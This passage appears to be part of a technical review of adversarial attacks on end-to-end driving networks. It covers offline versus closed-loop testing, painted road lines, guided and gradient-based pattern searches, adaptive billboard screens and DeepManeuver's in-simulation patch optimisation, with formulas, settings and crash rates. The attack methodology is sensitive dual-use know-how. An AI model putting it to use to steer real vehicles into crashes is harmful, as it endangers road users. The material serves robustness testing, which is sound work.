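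Ul Haq and colleagues approached the question as a software-testing problem. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which they described as the first empirical study of the subject, they examined two steering networks. In the longer version, they added a third network and looked for conditions under which offline testing, which takes fewer resources, could replace online testing. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation, and searched for features of the road, weather or traffic that would predict agreement between the two tests. They found no conditions under which the tests agreed with a probability above 71%.

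When offline and online tests disagreed, the network had nearly always passed offline and failed online, so a patch with a small effect offline may still be dangerous. Large average errors in the study went with severe departures from the lane, but this may not hold for patches, because the networks made those errors over a whole scenario and a roadside patch is in view for only a few seconds.

As late as 2025, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* said that earlier attempts to predict online results from offline ones had rarely gone beyond simplistic settings. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 image perturbations, such as noise, blur and colour changes, both offline and in simulators. They cite both papers by Ul Haq's team and a 2023 replication by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella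 in support of the view that offline tests are inadequate for finding system-level failures.

The offline part used SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. SegFormer's score is the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. In the closed-loop part, a DAVE-2 network controlled both steering and throttle on ten roads each in the Udacity simulator and in Donkey Car, which simulates a small radio-controlled car. Each perturbation had five strengths, so every percentage below covers 50 drives in one simulator.

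| Perturbation | Offline overlap | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Black rectangles | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |

In offline tests, scattered pixels did serious damage and changes in contrast did almost none, but on the road the results were reversed. The reversal is weaker evidence against offline tests than it appears, because the two parts used different networks for different tasks, and the networks may explain the difference. Separating the effect of the network from that of the test would require running the same perturbations on DAVE-2 with recorded images.

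A failure count is more informative when it is broken down by type. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted a drive as failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds. With increased saturation in the Donkey Car simulator, the car failed more than half of its drives, but all 27 failures were timeouts, so a road-departure rate would have been zero. They also measured jitter, which is how fast the car's distance from the lane's centre changes, relative to the lane's width. In the Udacity simulator, one kind of noise caused no failures but made the car less steady, raising its jitter from 2.8% to 9.4%.

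### Why a benign patch is needed

When Lambertenghi and colleagues added the black rectangles to the camera image, the DAVE-2 car in Donkey Car failed to complete a third of its drives, although the rectangles were not optimised against the network. They may have covered parts of the road, which a billboard normally doesn't. Still, the result shows that a network of this type can fail because of a shape that was not in its training data, even if nobody designed the shape to mislead it.

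With a benign patch as the control, the effect of the optimisation is

effect = failure rate with the adversarial patch − failure rate with the benign patch

and the same subtraction works for the average distance. It also removes failures that have nothing to do with any picture. In a later experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a DAVE-2 network completed only 64% of drives on new roads in normal weather, so a raw failure rate of 36% there would say nothing about an attack.

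Distances also need such a baseline. For DeepBillboard's push to the left on the straight road, the average distance was 1.99 metres, yet von Stein and colleagues describe the paths as close to the centreline. Some of that distance may therefore come from ordinary variation between drives or from how it was computed. Their main comparison doesn't include an ordinary picture, so it doesn't show how much.

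The control needs repeated drives too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car leaves the road in 30% of 500 drives past an adversarial patch and in 25% of 500 drives past an advertisement. The difference is five percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points if all the drives are independent, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. If groups of ten drives share a patch, as in the *DeepManeuver* study, the uncertainty is probably larger.

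## Can road markings and changing screens steer a simulated car?

The billboards of Zhou and von Stein stand beside the road and show a fixed picture. Other researchers have put the pattern on the road itself, among the lane lines and kerbs, or on a screen that changes as the car approaches. They tested both in closed-loop CARLA simulations, so their results include lane departures and crashes.

### Black lines

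Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, drew plain black lines on a simulated road. They wanted a pattern that human drivers would ignore, as they ignore tyre marks. Two numbers describe a single line, its position across the road and its rotation angle, and a pair of parallel lines needs a third for the gap between them. A billboard needs thousands of colour values. The team drew the lines on a 200 × 200 pixel canvas, as wide as the road, which they added to CARLA.

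Two agents that come with CARLA drove the car. One learned by imitation, like DAVE-2, but it also receives the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It controls the throttle and brake as well as the steering. The other agent learned by trial and error, with rewards for good driving.

The team tried out patterns in the simulator and used no gradients. A crash is a poor target for such a search because it either happens or doesn't, so a pattern that almost causes one scores no better than a pattern that does nothing. Boloor and colleagues therefore scored each pattern δ by the sum of the steering angles while it was in view:

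S(δ) = Σ θᵢ(δ)

where θᵢ is the steering in frame i. They count angles to the right as positive, so the largest sum should push the car to the right and the smallest to the left. The sum for the unattacked drive is a constant. For a fixed number of frames, ranking patterns by S is thus the same as ranking them by their average signed difference from that drive, and errors in opposite directions cancel here too.

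On a right-hand bend, the team tested 375 double-line patterns. The three with the lowest sums looked much like the three that caused the most violent collisions, so the sum was a reasonable proxy for crashes on that road. Successful patterns had rotation angles in a narrow range, from 90 to 115 degrees, and small gaps worked slightly better than large ones. Straight roads and left-hand bends produced fewer serious infractions. Double lines did more harm than single ones. Some patterns worked against both agents, though the imitation agent was more robust.

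The sweep also provides a rough control. All 375 patterns were black lines on the same bend, and some caused only minor infractions, so paint on the road alone doesn't explain the crashes.

Boloor and colleagues traced the 200 strongest activations in the imitation network's fifth layer back to the pixels responsible. In a frame from the right-hand bend without an attack, these pixels lay mainly along the double yellow line, and the network steered 0.58 to the right. With black lines painted on the road, they lay on the black lines, and the network steered 0.18 to the left. In a frame from an ordinary left-hand bend, they lay along the kerb, and the network steered 0.24 to the left. The team suspects that the network responds to the painted lines as it would to a kerb. This is plausible, but it rests on three frames, and the team did not test whether removing the kerb from the left-hand bend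 changed the steering.

### A guided search

In a follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) let the two lines rotate separately, which gives four parameters. Searching a grid with steps of 20 pixels would then take 12,960 drives, compared with about 375 for a single line. They estimate that this would take 45 days, but at their reported 20 to 40 seconds per drive, it would take three to six days.

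They replaced the grid with Bayesian optimisation, a method for cases in which each trial is expensive and no gradient is available. From the drives so far, a statistical model predicts the score μ of any untested pattern and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. The program then tests the pattern with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far, y:

EI = (μ − y) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y)/σ

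Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. As an invented example, suppose the best score is 10. A pattern with μ = 9 and σ = 0.5 has an expected improvement of about 0.004. A pattern with μ = 7 and σ = 3 has an expected improvement of about 0.25, so the program tests it next, although its predicted score is lower. The program updates the model after each drive.

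Each search consisted of 400 drives with random patterns and 600 guided ones. The team compared three scores: the steering sum, the distance between the attacked and unattacked paths, and the sum of absolute steering differences,

A(δ) = Σ | θᵢ(δ) − θᵢ(0) |

where θᵢ(0) is the steering in the unattacked drive. The table gives the share of the 600 guided drives with each kind of infraction. One drive can count in several columns.

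| Road | Score | Opposite lane | Off road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand bend | steering sum | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Left-hand bend | path distance | 35.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Left-hand bend | absolute differences | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | steering sum | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | path distance | 76.2% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Straight | absolute differences | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right-hand bend | steering sum | 24.5% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
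| Right-hand bend | path distance | 40.2% | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| Right-hand bend | absolute differences | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

Unlike von Stein and colleagues' figures, these aren't failure rates for finished patterns. A guided search favors patterns like those that have already worked, so the 95.2% rate reflects the search more than it reflects how many line patterns are dangerous or how reliably any one of them works.

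The choice of score made a large difference. On the straight road, a car that swerves and then steers back adds almost nothing to the steering sum, because the swerve and the correction cancel. The imitation agent was good at such corrections because it had trained on drives that began from randomly disturbed positions. With absolute differences, the correction raises the score instead, but the search can no longer be aimed at a particular direction.

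The steering sum's 81.8% on the left-hand bend is less impressive than it looks. Boloor and colleagues describe the aim there as a crash to the right, but every infraction was in the opposite lane, which lies to the left. They also found that a successful pattern there changed the throttle, which the sum of steering angles doesn't measure, so the car sped up and got further along its path.

### Taking another turn

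The follow-up also introduced hijacking, Boloor and colleagues' term for an attack in which the pattern makes the car take a different route at a junction without any infraction. They first drove through the junction with the command for the wrong route, such as "turn right", and recorded the steering. Then they restored the correct command and searched for lines that made the steering match the recording as closely as possible. The imitation agent has a separate set of output layers for each command, so the lines had to make the layers for one manoeuvre produce the steering for another.

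| Correct route | Intended wrong route | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Right | straight | 25.9% |
| Left | straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | right | 14.8% |
| Left | right | 14.3% |
| Right | left | 1.4% |
| Straight | left | 0.0% |

Stopping the car from turning was easiest, which only requires the network to steer less. Left turns were almost impossible to induce. This is a little surprising if the lines work by imitating a kerb that the car must steer left to avoid, although completing a left turn without an infraction takes much more than a swerve. The team's version of CARLA had only three-way junctions, so the results may depend on the layout of those junctions.

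### Gradients through recorded video

Bayesian optimisation still needs a full drive for every pattern it tries. In *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) avoided most of these drives by using gradients, which show how the steering would change if a shape on the road were slightly longer or a different colour. The simulator can't supply these gradients, so they approximated its images through differentiable compositing, which draws the shapes into recorded frames with a formula that has usable derivatives.

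Their patterns consist of one to five rectangles. Each has a width, length, sideways offset and rotation, plus three colour values, so five rectangles have 35 parameters. For one rectangle, the new value of a pixel is

I = (1 − V) · I₀ + V · (C·c + b)

where I₀ is the recorded pixel, c the rectangle's colour and V the share of the pixel that the rectangle covers. V is 1 inside the rectangle, 0 outside and in between at the edge. A perspective mapping like Zhou and colleagues' determines where the rectangle falls in each frame. The matrix C and the vector b convert the painted colour to the one the camera records. Zhou and colleagues had estimated their colour correction from a single colour, whereas Yang and colleagues fitted theirs to 22.

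The gradient for the colour follows directly from the formula. The shape is harder, because moving an edge slightly switches a few pixels from road to paint and leaves the rest unchanged. For each shape parameter θ, the program therefore draws the frame at two neighbouring values, θ⁻ and θ⁺, and uses the difference:

∂L/∂θ ≈ Σ ∇I · ( I(θ⁺) − I(θ⁻) ) / ( θ⁺ − θ⁻ )

Here L is the loss, ∇I is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sum covers all pixels and frames. (Yang and colleagues multiply by the spacing θ⁺ − θ⁻ where the chain rule calls for division. The spacing is fixed for each parameter, so this only rescales the gradient, and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels such rescaling.)

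Patterns computed from recorded frames weaken as the car leaves the recorded path, so Yang and colleagues recorded four drives without a pattern, one with the agent's normal commands and three with random noise added to them. They then searched for a single pattern that shifts the steering in all four. This method covers only small departures from the path. DeepManeuver later went further by running the simulator as part of the optimisation.

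The team tested the finished patterns in CARLA on 40 stretches of road where the imitation agent drove without infractions when there was no pattern. They measured the average distance between the attacked and unattacked paths, presumably in metres:

| Rectangles | Bayesian optimisation | Gradients, one recorded drive | Gradients, four recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
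| 1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

The extra recordings helped in every row. With only one recorded drive, gradient-based optimisation did slightly worse than Bayesian optimisation for a single rectangle. Much of its advantage for simple patterns therefore came from anticipating the car's changed position.

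Bayesian optimisation did no better with more rectangles, although five can be stacked to look like one and so should be at least as effective. The reason is probably that 1,000 drives are too few to explore 35 parameters without a gradient, which gives a direction for changing all of them at once.

Yang and colleagues also drove each route ten times in traffic and added up penalty points, with 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a static object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. Unlike the leaderboard factors that Sahu and colleagues used, these points grow with each infraction. The averages were as follows:

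| Road | One black rectangle, Bayesian | One black rectangle, gradients | Five rectangles, Bayesian | Five rectangles, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.23 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 6.20 |
| Left | 4.70 | 4.75 | 5.60 | 7.05 |
| Right | 5.14 | 6.39 | 7.83 | 9.46 |

Driving to the right was again the most vulnerable case. Straight driving looked fairly safe until the team combined gradients with complex patterns, which raised the average penalty to roughly that of one collision per drive. A developer who had tested only with Bayesian optimisation would have underestimated this risk. The patterns also kept much of their effect in weather the team hadn't optimised them for. With five rectangles and gradients, the average over all roads fell from 7.43 at clear noon to between 5.50 and 5.65 under cloud, in rain and at sunset.

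The gradient-based method was also faster, taking about four hours for each stretch of road, compared with more than 22 for the 1,000 drives of Bayesian optimisation. Those four hours covered 74 simulator runs, nearly all to calibrate positions and colours, followed by 1,000 optimisation steps of 8 seconds each.

The comparison has two weaknesses, though. Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same score, the absolute value of the summed steering differences. In a closed-loop drive, a swerve and its correction cancel in that sum, which is why the steering sum had failed on straight roads. Their gradient method avoids this problem because it computes the score on recorded frames, in which the car never reacts to the pattern. Bayesian optimisation might have done considerably better with the sum of absolute differences, which the earlier work had found to be the best score. Yang and colleagues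 also count ties in favour of gradients when they report how often gradients did at least as well as Bayesian optimisation. For one black rectangle on straight roads, gradients did so 88% of the time, yet had the lower average penalty.

Using gradients requires a white-box attack, but Bayesian optimisation needs only the outcome of each drive, so it also works on systems with parts that have no useful derivative.

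### A screen that follows the car

A fixed pattern has to work from every position. *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) removes this constraint with a roadside screen. A camera in the billboard estimates the approaching car's position and heading, and the screen changes its image accordingly to try to steer the car along a path the attacker has chosen.

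They had described the method in an earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (2019). For each position i on the chosen path, they determine the steering command sᵢ that would keep the car on it. They then look for a screen image M that minimises

L(M) = Σᵢ E[ | f( T(xᵢ + M) ) − sᵢ | ] + R(M)

where xᵢ + M is the camera's view from position i with M on the screen, and f is the network. T is a random change in position, sharpness or brightness, and the average over such changes makes the image less sensitive to weather and measurement errors. The term R(M) penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The program can't know all the positions in advance, because they depend on the images the car has already passed. It computes an image for the starting position, works out where the car goes in response, adds the new position to the set and repeats.

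Patel and colleagues tested billboard images in CARLA against a conditional imitation network, the same type of agent that Boloor and colleagues attacked. In one scenario, a sequence of images made a car on a straight road cross into the opposite lane. The same sequence worked in heavy rain with traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the other scenario, a car that should have turned right drove straight towards the billboard, in normal light and at dusk. A single unchanging image was enough to cause this, which fits the finding that right turns are easy to disrupt.

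The conference paper shows the paths and steering commands of individual drives but gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it does. The evidence that the image needs to change is also weak. A single image failed on the straight road, but von Stein and colleagues' fixed patterns pushed their car off a straight road to the right in almost every drive. The two studies used different networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but an attack on a straight road evidently doesn't always require a video.

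Von Stein and colleagues object that the method assumes a billboard with a camera that tracks the car precisely. According to NYU Tandon, the team's engineering school, only a simulated billboard has done this so far. Von Stein and colleagues also wanted to include the method in their comparison but found neither an implementation nor enough detail to reproduce it. The claim that adaptive billboards are more powerful has therefore not been independently tested on steering networks.

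Some evidence comes from image classification. Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023), in *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, found that adaptive attacks produced the intended wrong label more often than static ones, by over 10% overall and up to 15% for some classes. The advantage was less clear once they accounted for the chance that a defender would detect the attack.

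### Comparing the surfaces

Nobody has tested all three surfaces against the same network on the same road, so any ranking by strength would be a guess. However, each surface has different advantages and requirements for an attacker. The billboard times below are calculated for a car travelling at 40 km/h.

| | Fixed billboard | Road markings | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible area | about 1% of the image at 28 m, growing to as much as 8% in Zhou and colleagues' recordings | up to the full width of the road, growing until the car drives over it | similar to a fixed billboard of the same size |
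| Time in view | about 2.5 s from 28 m away | at least 1.5 s in one of Boloor and colleagues' drives | similar to a fixed billboard, but with a new image for each position |
| Information needed | weights and recorded or simulated drives | results of many drives, or weights and calibration runs | weights and the car's live position |
| Plausibility | an odd picture in a place where people expect pictures | black lines resemble tyre marks, coloured rectangles don't | changing images are normal, but these images aren't |

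A network trained to follow lanes must respond to lines on the road, but billboards are largely irrelevant to its task. This may be why a road marking with three or four parameters can cause a crash, whereas the billboard attacks optimise at least 25 coloured squares. The network's reliance on lines also makes these failures harder to fix, since a network that ignored all unfamiliar lines might miss real lane markings.

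The plausibility row is the least certain. Boloor and colleagues call their lines unsuspicious in one place and conspicuous in another, and they didn't ask any drivers. Von Stein and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that someone could alter large parts of a road surface, which is highly regulated. Yang and colleagues' rectangles are even harder to pass off as wear, because the program sets their colours only for their effect on the steering. The later dirty-road-patch attack is meant to solve this by restricting the pattern to something that looks like stains on the asphalt.

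## What changes when the car acts on the attacked predictions?

A patch computed from recorded frames works best when the car doesn't react to it. If the patch changes the steering, the car leaves the recorded path, and its camera sees the patch from places and angles that the optimisation never covered. The more the patch changes the steering at first, the sooner this happens. Von Stein (2024), in *Improving Robustness of DNN-Dependent ADS*, calls such attacks self-defeating. *DeepManeuver* tries to avoid the problem by running the simulator while it computes the patch.

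### How a patch weakens itself

The view changes quickly once the car turns. The camera in von Stein's BeamNG tests has a 50° field of view and produces images 240 pixels wide. If the 50° is horizontal, a turn of 5° moves the billboard about 24 pixels across the image. At 28 metres, the billboard is only about 20 pixels wide, assuming it is roughly square, so the turn moves it to a part of the image that it didn't touch at that distance in the recording. A steady steering error of 0.2 turns this car by 5° in less than a second.

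The network may respond quite differently to the same colours in the new place. If the patch stops shifting the steering prediction in the intended direction, the network steers back towards the middle of the road. Von Stein and colleagues saw this with patches from earlier methods, which made the car deviate for a while before it recovered.

Zhou's and Yang's teams recorded more varied drives to reduce this problem, but they had to guess where an attacked car would go. In the CARLA attacks in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a program also computes the patch from collected images before the driving agent acts on it.

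### Optimising during the drive

DeepManeuver takes its images from the attacked car itself. The car first drives past the billboard without an attack, which supplies one set of images. It then starts again, and about 28 metres from the billboard the program begins a loop:

1. Choose a target for the steering, such as −1 for full left.
2. Improve the patch with 400 steps of projected gradient descent, using all the images captured so far.
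3. Put the new patch on the billboard.
4. Advance the simulator by one step, so that the network reacts to the patch and the car moves.
5. Capture the new camera image and the steering that the car actually carried out, add both to the sequence, and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or passes the billboard. In the study, it also ended once the car was so far off course that it would struggle to recover. The program judged this by estimating the area the car could reach within one second, and it stopped the loop when less than 60% of that area lay on the track. By a rough calculation, the area at 40 km/h is a fan about 11 metres long that extends almost 3 metres to either side.

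Von Stein (2025), in *Improving Robustness for ADS*, describes the method as adding system-level feedback to the attack loop. The program uses this feedback only while computing the patch. The test drives use the final version unchanged, so the patch is a fixed picture, unlike Patel and colleagues' screen.

Step 5 records the car's actual steering because the limit on how fast the wheels can be steered may keep the car from fully following the network's command. If the program used only the commands, it would optimise for a path that the car cannot follow.

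### Keeping the earlier steering

At step n, the program looks for the patch η that solves

η* = argmin [ L₁( f(xₙ + η), τₙ ) + Σ L₂( f(xₜ + η), ψₜ ) ]

where the sum runs over all earlier steps t. Here xₙ is the current image, τₙ the target for the steering, and ψₜ the steering that the car carried out at step t. L₁ and L₂ measure errors, and the plus sign inside f again stands for pasting the patch into the image.

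The first term moves the next command towards the target. The second discourages changes to the patch that would undo the early swerve. The test car has to pass through the earlier positions to reach the current one, so without that swerve it would never get to the place for which the later improvements were made.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car should first drift to the right and then straighten out. It has steered 0.2 to the right in two images, and the target for the third is 0.2 to the left. The program compares two patches by their mean squared error:

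| | First image | Second image | Current image | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Patch A | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.060 |
| Patch B | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.009 |

Patch A hits the current target exactly, so it would score better on the first term alone. But under patch A, a test car would turn left from the start and never drift to the right. Patch B is clearly better over all three images.

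Von Stein and colleagues use the mean squared error only for manoeuvres with several targets. To force the car off the road, they keep the target τ at −1 or 1 and minimise

L = −τ · mean( f(xₜ + η) − yₜ )

where yₜ is the recorded steering for earlier images and the target for the current one. (One example in their description of the method gives left a positive sign, but the study itself uses −1 for left.) The values yₜ don't depend on the patch, so they drop out of the gradient:

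∇L = −τ · mean( ∇f(xₜ + η) )

The program therefore pushes the steering in the same direction in every image, regardless of how the car steered there before. The loss still keeps the program from weakening the push on earlier images to strengthen it on the latest one. All the compared methods use the same loss, so in the off-road tests feedback mainly adds a better set of images.

It is also unclear whether the study weighted images in its loss. Von Stein and colleagues describe a loss that weights each image by its importance to the path, and the 2024 proposal bases the weights on how large the billboard appears in the image. But the loss formulas given for the study contain no such weights.

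### Leaving the road

The DAVE-2 network that the team had trained for BeamNG steered the car in six scenarios. The car drove along a straight road, a right-hand bend or a left-hand bend, and on each the patch was designed to push it either left or right. Each patch was a grid of 5×5, 10×10 or 15×15 coloured squares.

Von Stein and colleagues compared DeepManeuver with their version of DeepBillboard and with DBB+, which improves on that version by adding random noise to the images and using a second recording of the unattacked drive. They tested 50 patches for each method and combination, with ten drives past each patch, for a total of about 27,000 drives. The table gives the share of drives in which the car crashed or left the road.

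| Road | Push | DeepBillboard, 5×5 | DBB+, 5×5 | DeepManeuver, 5×5 | DeepManeuver, 10×10 | DeepManeuver, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | left | 0.6% | 8.8% | 26.4% | 30.4% | 21.0% |
| Straight | right | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Right-hand bend | left | 0.2% | 6.4% | 54.6% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Right-hand bend | right | 47.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 81.6% |
| Left-hand bend | left | 1.4% | 0.6% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
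| Left-hand bend | right | 67.6% | 88.2% | 85.6% | 31.2% | 6.0% |

Averaged over all 18 combinations of scenario and grid, the rates were 26.1% for DeepBillboard, 38.3% for DBB+ and 46.9% for DeepManeuver. DeepManeuver's rate was 20.7 percentage points higher than DeepBillboard's and 8.6 points higher than DBB+'s. DBB+, which has no feedback from the simulator, was already about 12 points above DeepBillboard, more than half of the 20.7-point difference.

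Feedback and the other improvements seem to depend on each other, so the total gain shouldn't be split into 8.6 points from feedback and 12 from the rest. On the straight road with a push to the left, DeepManeuver without noise succeeded in only 3.4% of drives, and DBB+ with noise hardly ever succeeded from the same starting distance. The two together reached 45.4%.

The average also covers large differences among the 18 combinations. DBB+ did better than DeepManeuver in five of them, and nearly a third of DeepManeuver's overall lead comes from just one, the push to the left on the right-hand bend with a 5×5 grid. Von Stein and colleagues describe DeepManeuver as the best method on every measure for the push to the right on the left-hand bend, but DBB+ was slightly ahead there with a 5×5 grid.

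A patch computed from recorded frames can still work in a closed loop, as DeepBillboard's pushes to the right on the straight road show. Feedback matters less when the network's steering is easy to change, because the car can leave the road before the patch loses its effect.

### Why pushes to the right work better

DeepManeuver's patches succeeded in 76% of drives when they pushed the car to the right and in 17% when they pushed it to the left. Von Stein and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to right turns, so that small changes to an image can shift its output a long way in that direction. The training track has five right-hand bends and one left-hand bend, and the training data contain more right turns than left turns.

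They see further support in the left-hand bend, where pushes to the right were least successful. The data contained few left-hand bends, and they argue that the network therefore had less opportunity to overfit to such roads and was more robust there. This part of the argument is less convincing, since a network could just as well be less reliable on roads it has rarely seen.

A simpler version of the hypothesis is that a network trained mostly on right turns tends to steer right whenever an image is unfamiliar. This would fit the failed attempts to steer the car left on the straight road, when it drifted slightly right. The billboard's position could also contribute, because it determines which part of the image the patch covers and for how long.

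These explanations would be fairly easy to separate. Developers could mirror every training image, reverse the sign of its steering command and train a second network. If the same billboard could push that network to the left more easily than to the right, the training data would be the likely cause. If pushing it to the right were still easier, the position of the billboard or the shape of the road would be a better explanation.

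### Noise and starting distance

Von Stein and colleagues examined two more settings on the straight road with a push to the left. They chose this scenario because DeepManeuver's success rates there were not close to 0% or 100%, so an increase or a decrease would show.

The first setting was the noise. At each step of gradient descent, the program adds fresh random values to every pixel, so the patch can't rely on the exact colours of a few pixels in the recorded images. With a starting distance of 24 metres, the success rates were as follows:

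| Noise variance | DBB+ | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| 1/25 | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 1/20 | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| 1/15 | 0.0% | 31.2% |
| 1/10 | 0.8% | 45.4% |
| 1/5 | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The best value, 1/10, adds strong noise. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the figure is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.32, almost a third of the range. At 1/5, the noise probably obscures too much of the image for the gradient to be useful. Von Stein and colleagues chose 1/5 as the maximum because many pixels reach the limits of the scale at that level, which shifts the average brightness.

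The rate jumps from 1.4% to 25.8% when the noise increases from 1/25 to 1/20, which is surprisingly steep for such a small change. Chance probably doesn't explain it, because two combinations of settings appear twice in the results with similar rates each time (27.2% and 31.2% for one, 30.4% and 31.4% for the other). But the tests cover only one scenario, and the best amount of noise may be different in others. The main comparison used 1/15, so DeepManeuver could probably have done better on the straight road with more noise.

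The starting distance is how far the car is from the billboard when the program begins to collect images. With noise of 1/15 and a 10×10 grid, DeepManeuver succeeded in 5.4% of drives at a starting distance of 20 metres, 27.2% at 24 metres and 31.4% at 28 metres. DBB+ succeeded in at most 2.8% of drives and DeepBillboard in at most 1.0%. The program couldn't detect the billboard's corners from beyond 28 metres, and at less than 20 metres the billboard might be out of view for a car in the middle of the road.

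A longer approach gives the car more time to drift. By the earlier drift formula, a steady error would move it about twice as far sideways over 28 metres as over 20. Images from further away also let the program start the deviation early, when a small change of direction most affects where the car ends up.

### Why coarse patches often win

DeepManeuver's average success rate fell as the grid became finer, from 62.5% with 5×5 squares to 44.6% with 10×10 and 33.4% with 15×15. The other two methods also did best on average with the coarsest grid. In principle, a finer grid should never be worse. A 15×15 grid can reproduce any 5×5 pattern exactly by giving each block of nine squares the same colour, and it has 675 colour values to adjust, compared with 75 for the 5×5 grid.

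Von Stein and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since the fine patches worked well on the images used to compute them but worse in the test drives. The billboard's size in the image makes this plausible. At 28 metres the billboard is about 20 pixels wide, so a square in the 5×5 grid measures about four pixels on a side, and one in the 15×15 grid little more than one. If the car is slightly off the expected path, the fine squares fall on different pixels or blend with their neighbours, while the large squares still cover mostly the same pixels.

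Test drives in BeamNG always differ slightly from the drive used to produce the patch, which makes patches with fine detail less effective. Tests on the original recordings don't have this variation, which may be one reason why Zhou and colleagues' much finer patterns did well in their digital tests.

Two methods were exceptions on the right-hand bend with a push to the left. DeepBillboard improved from 0.2% with the coarse grid to 17.6% with the fine one, and DBB+ improved from 6.4% to 16.6%, while DeepManeuver fell to 3.4%. The best grid therefore depends on the method and the road, and a developer who tried only one grid could miss a dangerous patch. The finer grids may also have needed more than the 400 optimisation steps that all three grids were given. Longer runs with 15×15 squares would test this.

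### Several targets in a row

A patch needs to cause only one kind of error to make the car drive off the road. Von Stein and colleagues also wanted to know whether a fixed patch could take the car through a sequence of positions, so they chose three manoeuvres: driving into the billboard, changing lanes and cutting a corner.

The program now calculates a new steering target at every step. To steer the car into the billboard, it uses the car's turning radius at its current speed and the angle between the car's heading and the billboard. In a manoeuvre with fixed points on the road, a car that has drifted to the left of the next point gets a target to the right. When the car reaches that point, the program moves on to the next one. The images no longer include the recording of the unattacked drive, since the target now depends on where the car is.

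For each manoeuvre, the team computed 25 patches with 10×10 squares and drove past each one ten times. A drive succeeded if the car's centre of mass passed within a metre of every target point. Von Stein and colleagues report these rates:

| Manoeuvre | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hit the billboard | 98.6% |
| Cut the corner | 68.4% |
| Change lanes | 51.5% |

Hitting the billboard was the easiest goal. The car followed the middle of the road for most of the approach and turned only near the end. The test drives therefore stayed close to the drive used to make the patch, so the changed steering had little opportunity to weaken the patch's effect. Von Stein and colleagues give the same explanation for the high success rate.

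For the lane change, the car had to turn right and then straighten out, so the same picture had to produce opposite corrections from different positions. The strict one-metre limit also contributed to the low rate. In most of the corner-cutting drives, the car passed close to the inside edge of the bend, but in three it went straight on where it should have turned. The team doesn't know why but suspects small differences between the drives.

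No other available method could be used to attempt these manoeuvres with a fixed patch, so there is nothing to compare the rates with. The rates still show that a patch can have different effects at different points on the road without a changing screen.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that adjusts to the victim's movements during the drive. It displays patches on a vehicle driving in front of the victim. It estimates the victim's position from GPS measurements, switches between precomputed patches and adjusts the front vehicle's position. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack lasts much longer than a drive past a billboard, but it needs a second vehicle and constant tracking, whereas DeepManeuver needs the car's position only while it computes the patch.

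### What the feedback costs

DeepManeuver repeats the optimisation at every step, while the other two methods run it once. These are the average times for one patch on the straight road with a push to the left:

| Starting distance | DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 33 seconds | 156 seconds |
| 28 m | 53 seconds | 405 seconds |

With the longer approach, DeepBillboard's running time grows by a factor of 1.6 and DeepManeuver's by 2.6, which is almost exactly the square of 1.6. This would be expected if DeepManeuver adds an image at every step and then optimises over all of them again. Its running time would therefore increase quickly with longer approaches or higher camera frame rates.

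The 50 patches for one combination take between five and six hours to generate, at 405 seconds each, not counting the test drives. That is practical for testing a finished system, but it would be slow as a routine check after every change to the network. Von Stein and colleagues suggest running parts of the computation in parallel, abandoning weak patches early and optimising only every few steps. They expect developers to use the method late in testing anyway, because it needs a complete simulated vehicle.

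The program saves some time by pasting the patch into the camera images with a perspective mapping. Having the simulator redraw the billboard in every earlier image would include the effects of light and weather but take much longer.

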